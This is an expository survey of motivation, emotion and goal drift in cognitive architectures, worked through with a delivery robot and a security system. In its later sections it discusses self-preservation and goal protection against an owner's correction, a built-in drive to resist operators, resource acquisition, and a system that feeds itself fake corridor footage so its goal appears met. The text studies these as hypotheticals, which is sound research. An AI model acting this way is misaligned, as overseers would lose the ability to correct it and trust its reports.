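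The goal of delivering a parcel is complete when the customer has it, but curiosity has no such end point because there is always somewhere less familiar to go. This is useful in a search task, but in the delivery robot, curiosity would compete with the delivery goal whenever the route passed an unknown alley. The designer would have to limit its strength or switch it off when a delivery was due.

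Another addition concerned time. USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Cognitive Architecture*, a list of the group's publications, includes work by Rosenbloom and Ustun from 2019 on building Temporal Motivation Theory into the architecture's decisions. Piers Steel and Cornelius König proposed this theory to explain, among other things, why people procrastinate. In a simplified form, it states that

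motivation = (expectancy × value) / (1 + impulsiveness × delay)

Expectancy is the chance of success, and impulsiveness is how much a delay reduces a reward's appeal. Suppose delivering the parcel takes the robot 20 minutes, has a 90 per cent chance of success and has a value of 10. Charging takes 5 minutes, is certain to succeed and has a value of 4.

| Impulsiveness | Motivation to deliver | Motivation to charge |
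|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 / 3 = 3.0 | 4 / 1.5 ≈ 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 9 / 11 ≈ 0.8 | 4 / 3.5 ≈ 1.1 |

The more impulsive robot charges first, although both robots value the two outcomes equally. The formula adds a scale of value and an allowance for delay, which the comparison with a goal lacks. But an agent that discounts this way can, like a person, reverse its preference merely because time passes, choosing the larger reward when both are far off and the smaller one when it is close. This is desirable in a virtual human meant to behave like a person, but a delivery company would probably prefer a robot that keeps to its plan.

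More recent work has been about the architecture as a whole. According to the USC Institute for Creative Technologies, Jincheng Zhou and Ustun designed a successor called PySigma, and in 2024 Himanshu Joshi and Ustun discussed how to combine Soar and Sigma with large language models. Rosenbloom also worked on adding emotion to the agreed model of the mind, first with Larue, West and colleagues in *Emotion in the Common Model of Cognition* (2018). In the 2024 proposal, Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues link an emotion module to another that assesses the system's own thinking. Rosenbloom's memoir, *In Search of Insight* (2025), presents Sigma as one stage in a career of exploring architectures.

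### Missing appraisals, coping and a body

Surprise and desirability alone cannot distinguish most emotions. Without a measure of coping potential, Sigma cannot distinguish fear from anger, and like NARS it would appraise a pedestrian the same way on a dry road as on ice. The two variables also leave out who caused an event, which guilt and anger depend on. Rosenbloom and others have used Sigma to model how one agent reasons about another's beliefs and aims, which is some of what judging blame requires. But blame also requires more than a distance between two distributions, and it is hard to see how Sigma could compute it with an equally simple formula.

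The 2015 design also lacks coping, which completes the cycle in EMA. In EMA, the intensity of an emotion is roughly how good or bad an outcome is, multiplied by its probability. If a late delivery has a utility of −10 and the robot puts its probability at 60 per cent, the intensity is 6. An EMA-style robot could lower this intensity in several ways.

| Response | Utility | Believed probability | Intensity | Does the real risk fall? |
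|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take a faster route | −10 | 0.1 | 1.0 | Yes |
| Decide that lateness hardly matters | −2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | No |
| Assume that all will be well | −10 | 0.1 | 1.0 | No |

People use all three responses, so a convincing virtual human should too. The last two are forms of emotion-focused coping and would be faults in a working robot.

The two appraisals in Sigma only read the goal, so the system cannot use them to escape a bad result by rewriting the goal. This makes the 2015 design easier to control than a fuller model of emotion would be. But this protection is a by-product of an incomplete design, and a designer who later added coping for realism would have to decide which goals coping could change.

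Finally, Sigma's appraisals are not grounded in a body. A low battery matters to the robot only if someone has written a goal about its charge, and even then the difference from that goal does not reflect how urgent the need is. If we represent the battery at 15 per cent charge as (0.15 full, 0.85 empty) and the goal as (1, 0), the difference is 0.78. At 5 per cent it rises only to 0.88, although the robot is about to stop in the road. In animals, by contrast, hunger or pain can grow until it overrides everything else.

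## Needs, drives and rewards in other architectures

Building needs into an architecture can make a low battery matter more to an agent as it empties. MicroPsi and CLARION agents work out their goals from a fixed set of built-in needs. An extension of Soar instead turns the agent's feelings into a reward for learning. La VIDA uses a motivation system to help an agent choose new goals when its old ones no longer make sense.

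### MicroPsi's needs, urges and motives

Joscha Bach based MicroPsi on the Psi theory of the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner. Its agents have bodily needs, such as energy and freedom from damage, and social needs, such as signs of acceptance from others. They also need certainty, which they get by learning what to expect, and competence, which they get by succeeding at things.

Each need has a target level. When the actual level falls below the target, the gap produces an *urge*. Events that narrow the gap produce a pleasure signal, and events that widen it produce displeasure. The agent learns from these signals which situations and actions affect which needs. A *motive* combines an urge with a situation that the agent expects to satisfy it. In the delivery robot, a low battery would produce an urge for energy, and experience would turn this urge into a motive to reach a particular charging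 station.

None of these needs is about delivering parcels. The designer would have to connect delivery to a need, for instance by letting customers' thanks satisfy the need for acceptance. The robot would then learn to deliver parcels to get thanked, and if holding doors open earned thanks faster, it would have a reason to do that instead. In NARS, a user can enter delivery directly as a goal.

MicroPsi chooses between motives based on how strong each urge is and how likely the agent is to satisfy it. A simplified version multiplies the two numbers. Suppose a delivery robot on its way to a customer has an urge for acceptance of 0.6 and an urge for energy of 0.7, with a 90 per cent chance of satisfying either. Delivery scores 0.54 and charging scores 0.63. A robot that always followed the strongest motive would turn back to charge, and might turn round again once it had charged a little.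 MicroPsi therefore adds a bonus, the *selection threshold*, to the current motive. With a bonus of 0.15, delivery scores 0.69 and the robot keeps going. If the urge for energy rises to 0.8, charging scores 0.72 and the robot changes course.

Bach treats emotions as patterns in a few settings that affect all of the agent's processing. These settings include arousal, the level of detail at which the agent perceives and plans, and the selection threshold. An angry agent, for example, has high arousal, a high threshold and a low level of detail, so it acts quickly, considers few alternatives and sticks to its aim. This effect is broader than in NARS, where hope and fear raised the priority of a single goal.

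Dörner's group compared Psi agents with people playing the same simulation game. This comparison can show whether the agents behave like people, but not whether having needs improves their performance.

### CLARION's drives

Ron Sun's CLARION has a separate motivational subsystem with seventeen primary drives. Six are mostly bodily, including food, sleep and avoiding danger. The other eleven include curiosity, fairness, honour (following social norms), deference (willingly serving someone of higher status), and dominance and power. An agent can acquire further drives through conditioning or instruction.

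The strength of a drive is roughly

strength = gain × stimulus × deficit + baseline

The deficit is how far the need is from being met, and the stimulus is how relevant the present situation is to the drive. The gain sets how much the drive matters to this agent. Suppose the robot's energy drive has a gain of 1, a deficit of 0.85 and a baseline of 0.05. If the stimulus is 0.6, the strength is 0.56. If a charger comes into view and raises the stimulus to 1, the strength rises to 0.90. Because the formula multiplies the deficit by the stimulus, the designer has to be careful about what counts as relevant. If only a visible charger counted, the drive would fall to 0.05 whenever no charger was in sight, however low the battery was.

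A *metacognitive subsystem*, which monitors and adjusts the rest of the system, then turns drives into goals. In the simplest case, a goal's strength is the sum of the drives' strengths, each multiplied by that drive's relevance to the goal. Suppose deference has a strength of 0.5 and a relevance of 0.8 to delivering the parcel, and honour has a strength of 0.4 and a relevance of 0.5 to the same goal. The energy drive has a strength of 0.56 and a relevance of 0.9 to charging.

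deliver: 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.60

charge: 0.9 × 0.56 ≈ 0.50

CLARION chooses at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(strength/τ). The temperature τ sets how random the choice is. At a temperature of 0.1, the robot would choose delivery about 72 per cent of the time. The same subsystem uses the drives and goals to generate rewards for learning, so the agent does not depend on an external reward.

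CLARION appraises events both through fast, automatic processes and through slower, explicit reasoning. Larue and colleagues describe how it can also regulate its emotions by suppressing an action, suppressing the perception of a stimulus, or changing priorities among its motives. The last two resemble emotion-focused coping and could be dangerous in the robot. For example, it could relieve its worry about the battery by suppressing its perception of the battery reading.

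Sun's group used a survival game to examine how the balance of drives affects behaviour. Up to 120 agents lived on a grid of 40,000 squares, normally restocked to 2,400 food items. Each item supplied 50 units of energy. An agent used one unit per cycle and lived for at most 350 cycles. An agent that found food could keep all the energy or contribute 20 units to a common store that helped agents close to starvation. Drives for food, reproduction and honour competed to set each agent's goal, and the group varied the drives' gains between 0.5 and 1.

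Agents with a relatively strong food drive generally lived longer. When food was plentiful (3,600 items), a weaker honour drive also helped. With only 1,200 items, the balance of drives made little difference, apparently because every agent had to concentrate on food. The game shows that the gains affect behaviour. However, measuring lifespan naturally favours the food drive, and the comparison did not include agents without drives.

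Sun argues that stable, humanlike drives would make machines easier to trust, because people can better predict someone's behaviour when they know what motivates them. But a predictable agent is not necessarily safe. CLARION's list includes a drive for autonomy, which Sun defines as resisting control or influence by others. A robot with the full set of human drives would therefore have a built-in motive to resist its operators, though a designer can leave drives out, as in the survival game.

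### Appraisal in Soar

Soar chooses one operator at a time. Rules propose and rate operators, and a fixed procedure picks one. Laird (2022) explains in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* that the architecture does not prescribe any structure for goals, so programmers represent them however they like.

*A computational unification of cognitive behavior and emotion* (Marinier, Laird and Lewis, 2009) argues that such an agent must appraise events as part of its ordinary work. It needs to know which stimuli are sudden or relevant to its goal to choose what to attend to, and it needs to compare an event with its prediction to understand it. Scherer's theory lists these same judgements as appraisals. The paper's program includes eleven of his sixteen appraisal dimensions. Two of the eleven, control and power, concern coping potential, which NARS and the 2015 version of Sigma lack.

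The program combines the appraisals into an emotion, whose intensity is a surprise factor multiplied by an average of the other numerical appraisals. If p is the probability that the agent gave to its prediction and d is how far the event departed from it, then

surprise factor = (1 − p)(1 − d) + pd

Suppose the robot is 90 per cent sure that a gate will be open, and the other appraisals average 0.6. If the gate is closed, d is 1, the surprise factor is 0.9 and the intensity is 0.54. If the gate is open, d is 0 and the intensity is 0.06.

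Mood is a running summary of past emotions. In each cycle it moves 10 per cent of the way towards the current emotion and decays by 1 per cent. In this model, *feeling* is the combination of emotion and mood that the agent perceives. The combination formula nearly adds the two values when they are small but limits the result when they are large, and opposite values partly cancel. A setback that scores −0.5 for its effect on the goal becomes −0.53 when mood is −0.4 and −0.14 when mood is +0.4.

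### The maze experiment

Marinier and colleagues tested the model in a grid world similar to Pac-Man. The agent could sense only the four neighbouring squares and preferred not to move away from its goal. If a wall blocked the way, it created a temporary subtask with a looser aim, such as reaching a certain column. It could give up a subtask whenever its feeling was negative, with a probability that rose exponentially with the intensity of the feeling.

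The agent attempted each of five mazes 1,000 times. In the four it could solve, the goal was 44 moves from the start.

| Maze | What it required | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An open route with no walls in view | Always solved |
| 2 | The same route, lined with walls | Always solved, but more slowly |
| 3 | One subtask to get round a kink | Sometimes abandoned |
| 4 | Four subtasks | Sometimes abandoned |
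| 5 | Impossible to solve | Always abandoned |

Negative feelings outnumbered positive ones only in the impossible maze, where the agent gave up slightly sooner than in its failed attempts at the fourth maze. It therefore had some ability to recognise a hopeless task. But it also abandoned solvable mazes, including the fourth, where every subtask was bringing it closer to the goal. Its perfect record in the first two mazes does not show good judgement, because they required no subtasks and so gave it no chance to give up.

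Appraisal also distracted the agent. It disliked walls and was more likely to attend to anything strongly pleasant or unpleasant, so the walls in the second maze drew its attention even though the route was the same.

The experiment did not include an agent without emotions. Marinier and colleagues acknowledge that a program could decide to give up without emotions, but regard feelings as a natural way to make that decision. A simple agent that gave up after four subtasks without progress would solve the first four mazes every time and abandon the fifth. Feelings might work better where nobody knows a suitable limit in advance, but the experiment did not test this.

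### Feeling as a reward

In the maze experiment, feelings influenced when the agent gave up. A related version of Soar uses them for learning. Laird's *Extending the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2008) describes how the intensity of the current feeling becomes an internal reward for reinforcement learning, which adjusts the agent's numerical ratings of its operators. He reports that this significantly speeds up learning. Marinier's 2008 thesis, *A Computational Unification of Cognitive Control, Emotion, and Learning*, also uses the combination of feelings and reinforcement learning to set the learning rate and the amount of exploration automatically.

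The agent probably learns faster because feelings provide frequent feedback. A learner that receives a reward only at the exit of a maze has to find the exit by chance before it can learn anything, while appraisals can reward each step towards it. A plain reward for getting closer would also give frequent feedback, so faster learning does not by itself show that the agent needs emotion.

Using intensity as a reward creates a further problem, because the formula gives expected events low intensity. Suppose the robot scrapes its side going through a gate. If it expected with 90 per cent confidence to get through cleanly, and the other appraisals average 0.6, the penalty is 0.54. After several scrapes it predicts the next one with 95 per cent confidence. The surprise factor is then 0.05 and the penalty 0.03, leaving aside any lingering mood. The damage is the same each time, but the robot now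 has almost no reason to avoid it. A designer could prevent this by adding a separate penalty for damage that does not depend on surprise.

Laird was still cautious about emotion in 2022. He rated Soar's use of it as "partial", wrote that appraisal as a source of reward needed more work, and acknowledged that artificial agents might only need to imitate emotion when dealing with people.

### Motivation as a guide to new goals

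The goals of a robot working alone for months may stop making sense. For example, a delivery robot's company might close, with nobody available to give the robot another job. *La VIDA* (Addison, 2026), the abstract of a 2025 journal article, presents an agent designed for such situations. The agent can reason about its goals and choose new ones, and a humanlike motivation system both encourages and limits its choices.

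La VIDA looks for goals that have high utility and fit the agent's motivations. With the company gone, the robot might consider carrying shopping, with a utility of 0.7 and a fit of 0.9, or collecting scrap metal, with a utility of 0.8 and a fit of 0.3. If it multiplied the two scores, it would choose the shopping, which would score 0.63 against 0.24 for the scrap metal. The motivation system changes gradually as the agent learns what happens when it pursues different goals.

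Addison tested the design by removing the motivation system (an *ablation test*) and comparing the average utility of the goals that the agent achieved with and without it. With the motivation system, the agent pursued goals that were more useful on average, but the abstract does not give the size of the difference.

This is the most direct test of motivation among the designs discussed here, because it concerns the choice of goals and removes only the component being tested. But average utility doesn't measure how much the agent achieved in total. An agent that achieves two goals with a utility of 0.9 each has a higher average than one that achieves ten with a utility of 0.7 each, although its total utility is lower (1.8 against 7). Addison also wants the new goals to respect social norms, which average utility measures only if the utilities already account for those norms.

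### Emotion in the Common Model of Cognition

In 2018, Larue and colleagues examined where emotion could fit into the Common Model of Cognition, an agreed outline of a humanlike mind. Only some of the models they reviewed have a separate module for emotion.

Most of these architectures have no separate module for emotion. Instead, they attach numbers to the contents of existing memories. In one version of the architecture ACT-R, each memory has two values, one for how good or bad it is and one for how exciting it is. The system learns both values from rewards and adds them to the memory's activation, so it retrieves emotional memories more easily. A robot built this way would readily recall the alley where a van hit it. Another version, ACT-R/Φ, adds a module that simulates the body. It also has a separate module for emotional associations, because there is evidence that the brain forms these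 associations in distinct circuits.

The need to handle interruptions is a reason to give emotion separate machinery. Robert West, one of the group, and a colleague had pointed out that rule-based architectures have difficulty responding intelligently to unexpected events unless other modules run alongside the rules. While the robot's rules are planning a route, for example, another module has to detect the pedestrian. But Larue and colleagues want emotion to inform decisions without producing actions on its own, which is easier to ensure if emotion only adjusts existing processes.

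By 2024, Rosenbloom, Laird and their colleagues had moved towards giving emotion its own module, linked to another for self-assessment. Both have connections throughout the rest of the model, so emotion can still influence memory, perception and action. The proposal concerns what a humanlike mind contains, so even full agreement on it would not show that emotion improves a machine's performance.

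One result in the 2018 review concerns performance. An ACT-R model given more information than it could memorise did better when it used emotional value to decide what to keep than when it tried to memorise everything. This supports the idea that a system with limited memory should be selective, though other ways of selecting might have worked as well.

### The seven designs compared

| Design | Where wants come from | Built in | Learned | What appraisal or motivation changes | What has been tested |
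|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NARS | Users' goals and goals derived from them | Inference rules and conditions for seven emotions | Beliefs, derived goals and causes of emotion | Priority of goals | Aircraft game with and without emotion |
| LIDA | Feelings chosen for each agent | Feelings and the codelets that detect or appraise events | Attractions, aversions and habits | What wins attention, and how fast the agent learns | One agent that replicated reinforcer devaluation |
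| Sigma | Desired states set by the modeller | Formulas for surprise and desirability | Probabilities and values of actions | Detail of processing and choice of operator | Visual field and Eight Puzzle demonstrations |
| MicroPsi | Fixed needs | Needs, target levels and processing settings | Which situations satisfy which needs | Arousal, level of detail and persistence | Psi agents compared with human players |
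| CLARION | Primary drives | Seventeen drives and the process that sets goals | Further drives, rules and values of actions | Goals, rewards and style of processing | Survival game with different drive strengths |
| Soar with appraisal | Goals written by the programmer | Appraisal, mood and feeling | Ratings of operators | Attention, giving up and internal reward | Five mazes, and separate work on learning speed |
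| La VIDA | The agent's own choice of useful goals that fit its motivations | An initial motivation system | Adjustments to that system | Choice of goals | Ablation test on the utility of achieved goals |

The tests provide some evidence that affect or motivation can improve performance, although they concern different abilities. The NARS aircraft scored better with emotion, Soar learned faster when feelings supplied its reward, and La VIDA achieved more useful goals with its motivation system.

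These results do not show that the component has to resemble emotion. A fixed minimum priority might have helped the aircraft as much, and a plain reward for progress might have done the same for the Soar learner. La VIDA's result is harder to explain this way, but a plain rule for ranking goals by usefulness might also have raised the average.

The benefits also depend on the task. An aversion to walls slowed the Soar agent on an easy route, and negative feelings led it to abandon mazes it could have solved. Affect is most likely to help an agent that has several urgent needs, too little time to compare them all, and no designer on hand to adjust its priorities. None of these tests compared a full emotional system with a simple scheduler in that situation, so the size of any advantage there is unknown.

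## The argument that original goals cannot fix later goals

Addison designed La VIDA to replace its goals when they stopped making sense. Wang argues that any general-purpose system will come to pursue new goals, whether or not its designers want it to. In *Motivation Management in AGI Systems*, he concludes that the goals designers give a system are important but do not determine its overall effect on people.

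### Wang's premises

Wang's argument has five steps:

1. A general-purpose system has to work on problems for which its knowledge, time and memory are insufficient.
2. It therefore derives goals from beliefs that may be wrong. Achieving a derived goal may do nothing for the goal it came from, or may make that goal impossible to achieve.
3. The system lacks the time to consider all its goals at every decision and the memory to keep a full record of how it derived them.
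4. The goal behind a particular action can therefore conflict with the original goals.
5. Designers cannot stop dangerous goals from forming, so they should stop them from becoming dominant.

Designers might try to avoid the problem by letting the system adopt only goals that it can prove consistent with the original ones. In his online book *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang accepts that this is possible but thinks the result would be a conventional computer, which does only what its users literally ask. In his view, a system cannot be intelligent unless its goals can depart from the original ones. He does not regret such departures, because human nature also departed from the animal nature it grew out of.

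Wang also argues that a system whose goals never changed could still do harm in a situation it did not understand. For example, a system whose only goal is to keep a building safe might lock the fire exits if it had learned about burglars but not about fires.

### Stable goals and basic drives

Wang directs the argument partly against Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Friendly AI research programme. Yudkowsky hoped that an AI could "remain knowably stable in its goals" while repeatedly rewriting its own program. Wang replies that only a system with fixed axioms and unlimited resources could know the consequences of its actions accurately enough to do this.

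He is more sympathetic to Omohundro (2008), who argues in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. These drives are tendencies that follow from having almost any goal, unlike the built-in needs in CLARION, and they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". For instance, a security system might seek a backup power supply because it cannot guard a building while switched off.

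Wang agrees that systems will probably derive such goals, but he considers this account incomplete. A system with the goal of acquiring resources also has other goals, so it need not pursue resources regardless of the others. People have many goals that would be dangerous if nothing restrained them.

The two also disagree about how goals should combine. In a talk that Self-Aware Systems published as *The Basic AI Drives* (2009), Omohundro proposes that a machine choosing between chess and checkers use a utility function to weigh the options, and he expects self-improving systems to move towards having such a function. Wang wants the system to be driven by the combined effect of several separately specified goals, some of them vague. One reader of his paper objected that a program's goals are always exact, and only people's descriptions of them are vague. The numbers in NARS are exact, but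 a system told to keep a building safe still has to work out what safety covers, and it can act long before it has finished.

### A security system that comes to want surveillance

Suppose the owner of an office building gives a NARS-based system the goal of keeping the building safe, with the value (1.0, 0.9). The system believes, with the value (0.9, 0.9), that watching the corridors on camera keeps the building safe. It therefore derives a desire for surveillance with frequency 0.9 and confidence 0.73, which amounts to about 2.7 units of evidence.

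The owner later asks the system to find lost property, tell the cleaners which rooms are empty, and settle disputes about damage. Cameras help with all three tasks. If each adds the same amount of independent evidence, the desire for surveillance grows to about 10.8 units.

Then burglars hack into the camera network and use the pictures to see when the offices are empty. The system learns that the building would be safer without cameras, so its goal of safety now leads to a desire against surveillance. Let us assume that this desire is as strong as the earlier one and that NARS can merge the two, although its rule against overlapping evidence might prevent the merger.

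| Situation | Evidence for surveillance | Total evidence | Expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety alone supports it | 2.4 | 2.7 | 0.79 |
| Three other goals support it too | 9.7 | 10.8 | 0.87 |
| Safety now opposes it | 10.0 | 13.5 | 0.72 |

With a threshold of 0.6, the system keeps the cameras. So far, its only fault may be that it gave three conveniences too much weight against a burglary. Suppose the owner then withdraws the three other requests. As with the desire to sell a car, withdrawing the parent goals does not change the derived desire, so the expectation is still 0.72. Surveillance is now a goal in its own right, in the sense that none of the system's other goals explains the desire for it.

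### Mistaken means and changed ends

Wang had debated these questions in April 2012 with Luke Muehlhauser, then director of the Singularity Institute, an AI safety research centre. In a comment on their exchange, *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (2012), one reader objected that Wang had confused false beliefs with bad goals. Everyone agrees that a well-meaning AI can cause accidents by choosing the wrong means, but the reader was worried about systems that have the wrong ends.

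If the security system wants cameras only because it wrongly believes they keep burglars out, it has made a mistake about means, and correcting the belief should end its interest in cameras. If it still wants the cameras when it knows they help burglars and has no other reason to want them, its ends have changed.

By this test, insufficient knowledge does not produce new ends by itself. A chess program often misjudges positions but still tries to win. Wang's argument also requires derived goals to persist after the reasons for them no longer hold. NARS treats derived goals this way, but this does not follow from insufficient knowledge. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) supports Wang on a narrower point, that problem-solving requires the ability to set subgoals and that this ability creates risks. But a system can set subgoals freely and still discard them when the reasons for them no longer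 hold.

Means and ends are hard to tell apart in NARS because it assigns both the same kind of desire-value. The desire-values of safety and surveillance both measure evidence that an event leads to the overall desired state. Wang distinguishes *original* goals from derived ones by their source, while his critics distinguish *final* goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental ones. These distinctions do not coincide. "Switch on camera 3" is an original goal if the owner types it in, but hardly a final one. Surveillance began as a derived goal and came to function as a final one.

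### How much the shortage explains

Wang's premise of insufficient knowledge holds, because no system will ever know everything, but it does not show how far a system's goals will drift. Suppose a system derives a goal through five steps, each with a 90 per cent chance of being sound. The chance that the whole chain is sound is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. If each step in another system is 99.9 per cent reliable, the figure is 99.5 per cent. Both systems have insufficient knowledge, but the first needs much closer watching.

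In the dialogue, Muehlhauser made the related point that if a machine has a great deal of knowledge and its only final goal is to finish the video game *Super Mario Bros* within 30 minutes, we can be fairly confident that it will do so, even if we cannot predict its moves. Wang did not respond to this example, but he had argued earlier that an adaptive system's active goals keep changing with experience. He had also denied that conclusions about idealised agents with unlimited resources apply to systems like NARS. This second objection is fair against proofs that assume unlimited computation, but Muehlhauser's prediction assumes only a competent machine with a stable goal. They therefore disagreed mainly about whether the goal would be stable.

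The claim that a system cannot consult all its goals is also true but not decisive. If checking one goal takes a millisecond, checking 10,000 before each action takes ten seconds, which is too long, but checking five original goals takes only five milliseconds. It is harder to work out whether an action affects a goal at all. Whether a new camera leads to a burglary six months later depends on passwords, criminals and holiday schedules, and the system could reason about these indefinitely. It could therefore check a short list of protected goals regularly, but not reliably.

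The missing record of derivations looks more like a design choice than a result of limited storage. A system that made 1,000 inferences a second and stored 100 bytes about each would produce 8.6 gigabytes a day, or about three terabytes a year, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. NARS already keeps a limited record of a derived goal's origins, as Hahm and colleagues note. Searching the full history before every decision would take much more computation than storing it, and Wang's objection is stronger there. A record also cannot establish whether a goal is still useful. It could show that surveillance began as a way to keep the building safe, but the system would need new reasoning to find out that surveillance no longer serves that purpose.

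Wang's case against requiring proofs leaves out the options between a system that adopts only provably consistent goals and one that never checks its goals again. A system could adopt a goal as a guess, as NARS does, and review it when the beliefs behind it change. It would still make mistakes, but it would keep most of the flexibility that he associates with intelligence.

### Whether a capable system would protect its goals

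In his main reply to Wang, Muehlhauser used Bostrom's argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that a capable agent has a reason to keep its final goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them in the future. Suppose the security system's only goal is safe nights. It predicts 360 safe nights next year if it keeps this goal, and 340 if it comes to prefer surveillance. It judges both futures by its present goal, so it has a reason to prevent the change.

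Bostrom restricts the argument to final goals and expects an intelligent agent to revise its subgoals routinely. Much of what Wang describes is therefore compatible with Bostrom's view. Their views conflict on cases where a subgoal replaces the goal it served.

In such cases, Bostrom's argument requires the agent to know which of its goals are final, foresee the change and be able to stop it, and a system may lack these abilities. NARS does not mark any goal as final. It could derive the goal "keep wanting the building to be safe" from beliefs that wanting safety leads to protective work and that protective work leads to safety. But with beliefs of (0.9, 0.9), a goal two steps back from the original has an expectation of only 0.66, and it would compete for processing time like any other. The desire for surveillance also grows one derivation at a time, so there is no single decision to change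 goals that the system could refuse.

Bostrom also lists situations in which an agent might change its final goals deliberately:

- Others can see the agent's goals and respond to them. If burglars threaten to start a fire unless the doors open, a system that verifiably values never giving in to threats is a poor target.
- Others care what the agent's goals are, and it changes them to please or frustrate those people.
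- The agent has a goal about its own goals, like a person who wants to become more compassionate.
- Part of its goal costs more to store or process than is worthwhile, given how rarely that part would affect a decision.

The exception for storage costs gives Wang some support. A system short of memory has most reason to discard the parts of its goal that it seldom uses, and these may include precautions against rare disasters. If the building has a serious fire once in fifty years, the system could go decades without needing the part of its goal that concerns fire. Whether it makes sense to discard that part depends on both how likely a fire is and how bad it would be. NARS deletes whatever has the lowest priority without making this calculation.

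Some philosophers doubt that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that an agent is irrational in the relevant sense only if it fails to take the means to a goal it has. Once the security system has given up the goal of safety, it can no longer fail in this way with respect to that goal. Giving up the goal is therefore at no point irrational in this sense, even though keeping the goal would usually have helped the system achieve it.

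One reply in the online discussion of their paper is that future AI systems will plausibly maximise the expected total value of future states, judging each state by the values they hold now. Such a system would resist a change to its goals whether or not rationality demanded it. For a designer, whether the system would resist is the more important question, because its behaviour depends on how it evaluates the future and not on whether philosophers would call it irrational. Bostrom's case also needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin doubts that the existing accounts support Bostrom's more alarming conclusions.

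Even if Bostrom is right about capable systems, the building's owner has little reason to be reassured. A system that learns to protect its goals only after years of operation will protect the goals it has by then. If surveillance has already become one of those goals, the system would have a reason to stop the owner from removing that goal. A system's goals could therefore drift as Wang describes and then become stable as Bostrom describes, which would be worse than either alone.

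### What keeps one goal from dominating

Wang proposes letting dangerous goals form and relying on other goals to restrain them. In his book, he expects a system to reward promising and coherent goals, penalise those that deviate, and eventually settle on a fairly stable set, much like a personality.

A system's goals can be coherent with one another but not with its original goals. In the building, surveillance fitted well with finding lost property, directing cleaners and settling disputes. If a tenant had then asked for privacy, that request would have conflicted with these goals. As more of a system's goals drift, a preference for coherence favours the drifted goals and makes the original ones seem out of place.

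The way NARS adds up support creates another difficulty. Omohundro's basic drives are useful for almost any purpose, so almost every goal can contribute evidence for them. Suppose twenty goals each supply a weak guess that more computing power would help, and each guess contributes 0.39 units of evidence, the same as the guess about selling a car. Together they supply 7.8 units and an expectation of 0.94, which makes the combined desire stronger than most others. NARS is therefore most likely to reinforce the goals that Wang most wants to keep from dominating, unless another goal directly opposes them.

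Wang's comparison with people also leaves out much of what restrains them. A person who craves power gets tired, needs allies and lives among others of roughly equal strength. One reader of the dialogue asked how dangerous an average person would be with vastly superhuman power. Another answered that highly intelligent people do not generally frighten us, though none of them has ever had so large an advantage over everyone else.

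In the dialogue, Wang compared making an AI safe to educating a child and conceded that even careful control of its experience could not guarantee safety. Several readers took this as a reason not to build such a machine, since children often turn out badly despite their parents' efforts. Others replied that engineers, unlike parents, can inspect a system's internal states, copy the versions that turn out well and raise them in a virtual world. Wang rejected Muehlhauser's proposal to slow work on AI capabilities and speed up work on safety. He thought nobody yet had the evidence to ask others to slow down, and that researchers would learn how to educate these systems mostly by working with early ones. But his own argument weakens that position, because if designers cannot know in advance what goals a system will develop, they have more reason to be careful about how much power it has while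 they find out.

### Changes in motivation and changes in representation

A system's behaviour can also depart from its original goal while the goal stays exactly as the designer wrote it. In *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, Herd, Read and colleagues (2018) separate changes in what a system values, as when a person learns to like mushrooms, from changes in how it represents the world, as when a person decides that cows count as pets and so deserve the same protection. Either change can happen gradually through learning, which Herd and colleagues call drift, or through deliberate editing by the system itself, which they call hacking.

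| Kind of change | What happens | Example in the security system |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation drift | Learning changes what the system values | It comes to value surveillance apart from safety |
| Representation drift | Learning changes how the system interprets its goal | It comes to regard a building as safe only when nobody is inside |
| Motivation hacking | The system rewrites its values so that they are easier to satisfy | It replaces "keep the building safe" with "keep the alarm silent" |
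| Representation hacking | The system arranges its inputs or its picture of the world so that the goal appears achieved | It feeds itself recordings of empty corridors |

Wang's argument mainly concerns motivation drift. Herd and colleagues argue that the obvious remedy, fixing the goals permanently and letting nothing else acquire value of its own, makes representation drift more dangerous. In an example they take from earlier work, a designer gives a machine the goal of making diamonds and defines a diamond by how its carbon atoms are joined. When the machine learns that atoms consist of smaller particles, it may no longer apply the definition as the designer intended, and goals such as safety and happiness are much harder to define.

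This is also a problem for Bostrom's argument. The security system could protect the words "keep the building safe" from every alteration while its understanding of "safe" shifted towards "empty". It would not resist this shift, because it would not detect a change in its goal.

The process that makes people's motives drift also seems to partly protect people. Herd and colleagues describe a Christian who loses their faith but still thinks it worthwhile to help the poor. Helping began as a way to follow God's word but came to have value of its own. A security system might similarly have come to value free entry for tenants, at first only because they reported broken locks. If it later decided that an empty building was safest, it would still have a reason to let people in. The functional autonomy that Wang considers unavoidable can therefore sometimes preserve what the designer wanted, although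 nothing guarantees that the helpful goals will be the ones that become independent.

Hacking depends on how a system judges a possible change to itself. Herd and colleagues imagine someone who is offered an implant that produces permanent ecstasy, switching off just long enough for them to meet their physical needs. A person who judges the offer by their present goals would refuse, because they would stop caring about those goals, while a person who adds up future pleasure would accept. A version of Soar that learns from its own feelings, or a NARS system with a strong tendency to seek pleasure, might be closer to the second person if it could edit itself.

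Herd and colleagues conclude that designers face a dilemma. Humanlike motivation reduces the danger from representation drift but allows motivation drift and both kinds of hacking. Fixed goals prevent motivation drift and make hacking less likely, but a misinterpretation could then be catastrophic. They also doubt that a system would have the resources to evaluate every line of thought by predicting its full consequences, which the safest version of fixed goals would require. They rely on reasoning and examples and do not measure how severe the trade-off is.

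### How far the argument reaches LIDA and Sigma

Wang's premises about scarce time and memory apply to LIDA, where only one coalition wins each competition for attention. But a LIDA agent starts with feelings instead of original goals, and the drift occurs in its learned attractions. Suppose a LIDA security agent feels relief whenever its monitors show empty corridors. The monitors become attractive to it, as the charging sign did to the delivery robot. Herd and colleagues describe this kind of motivation drift, in which something that predicts a reward becomes rewarding itself.

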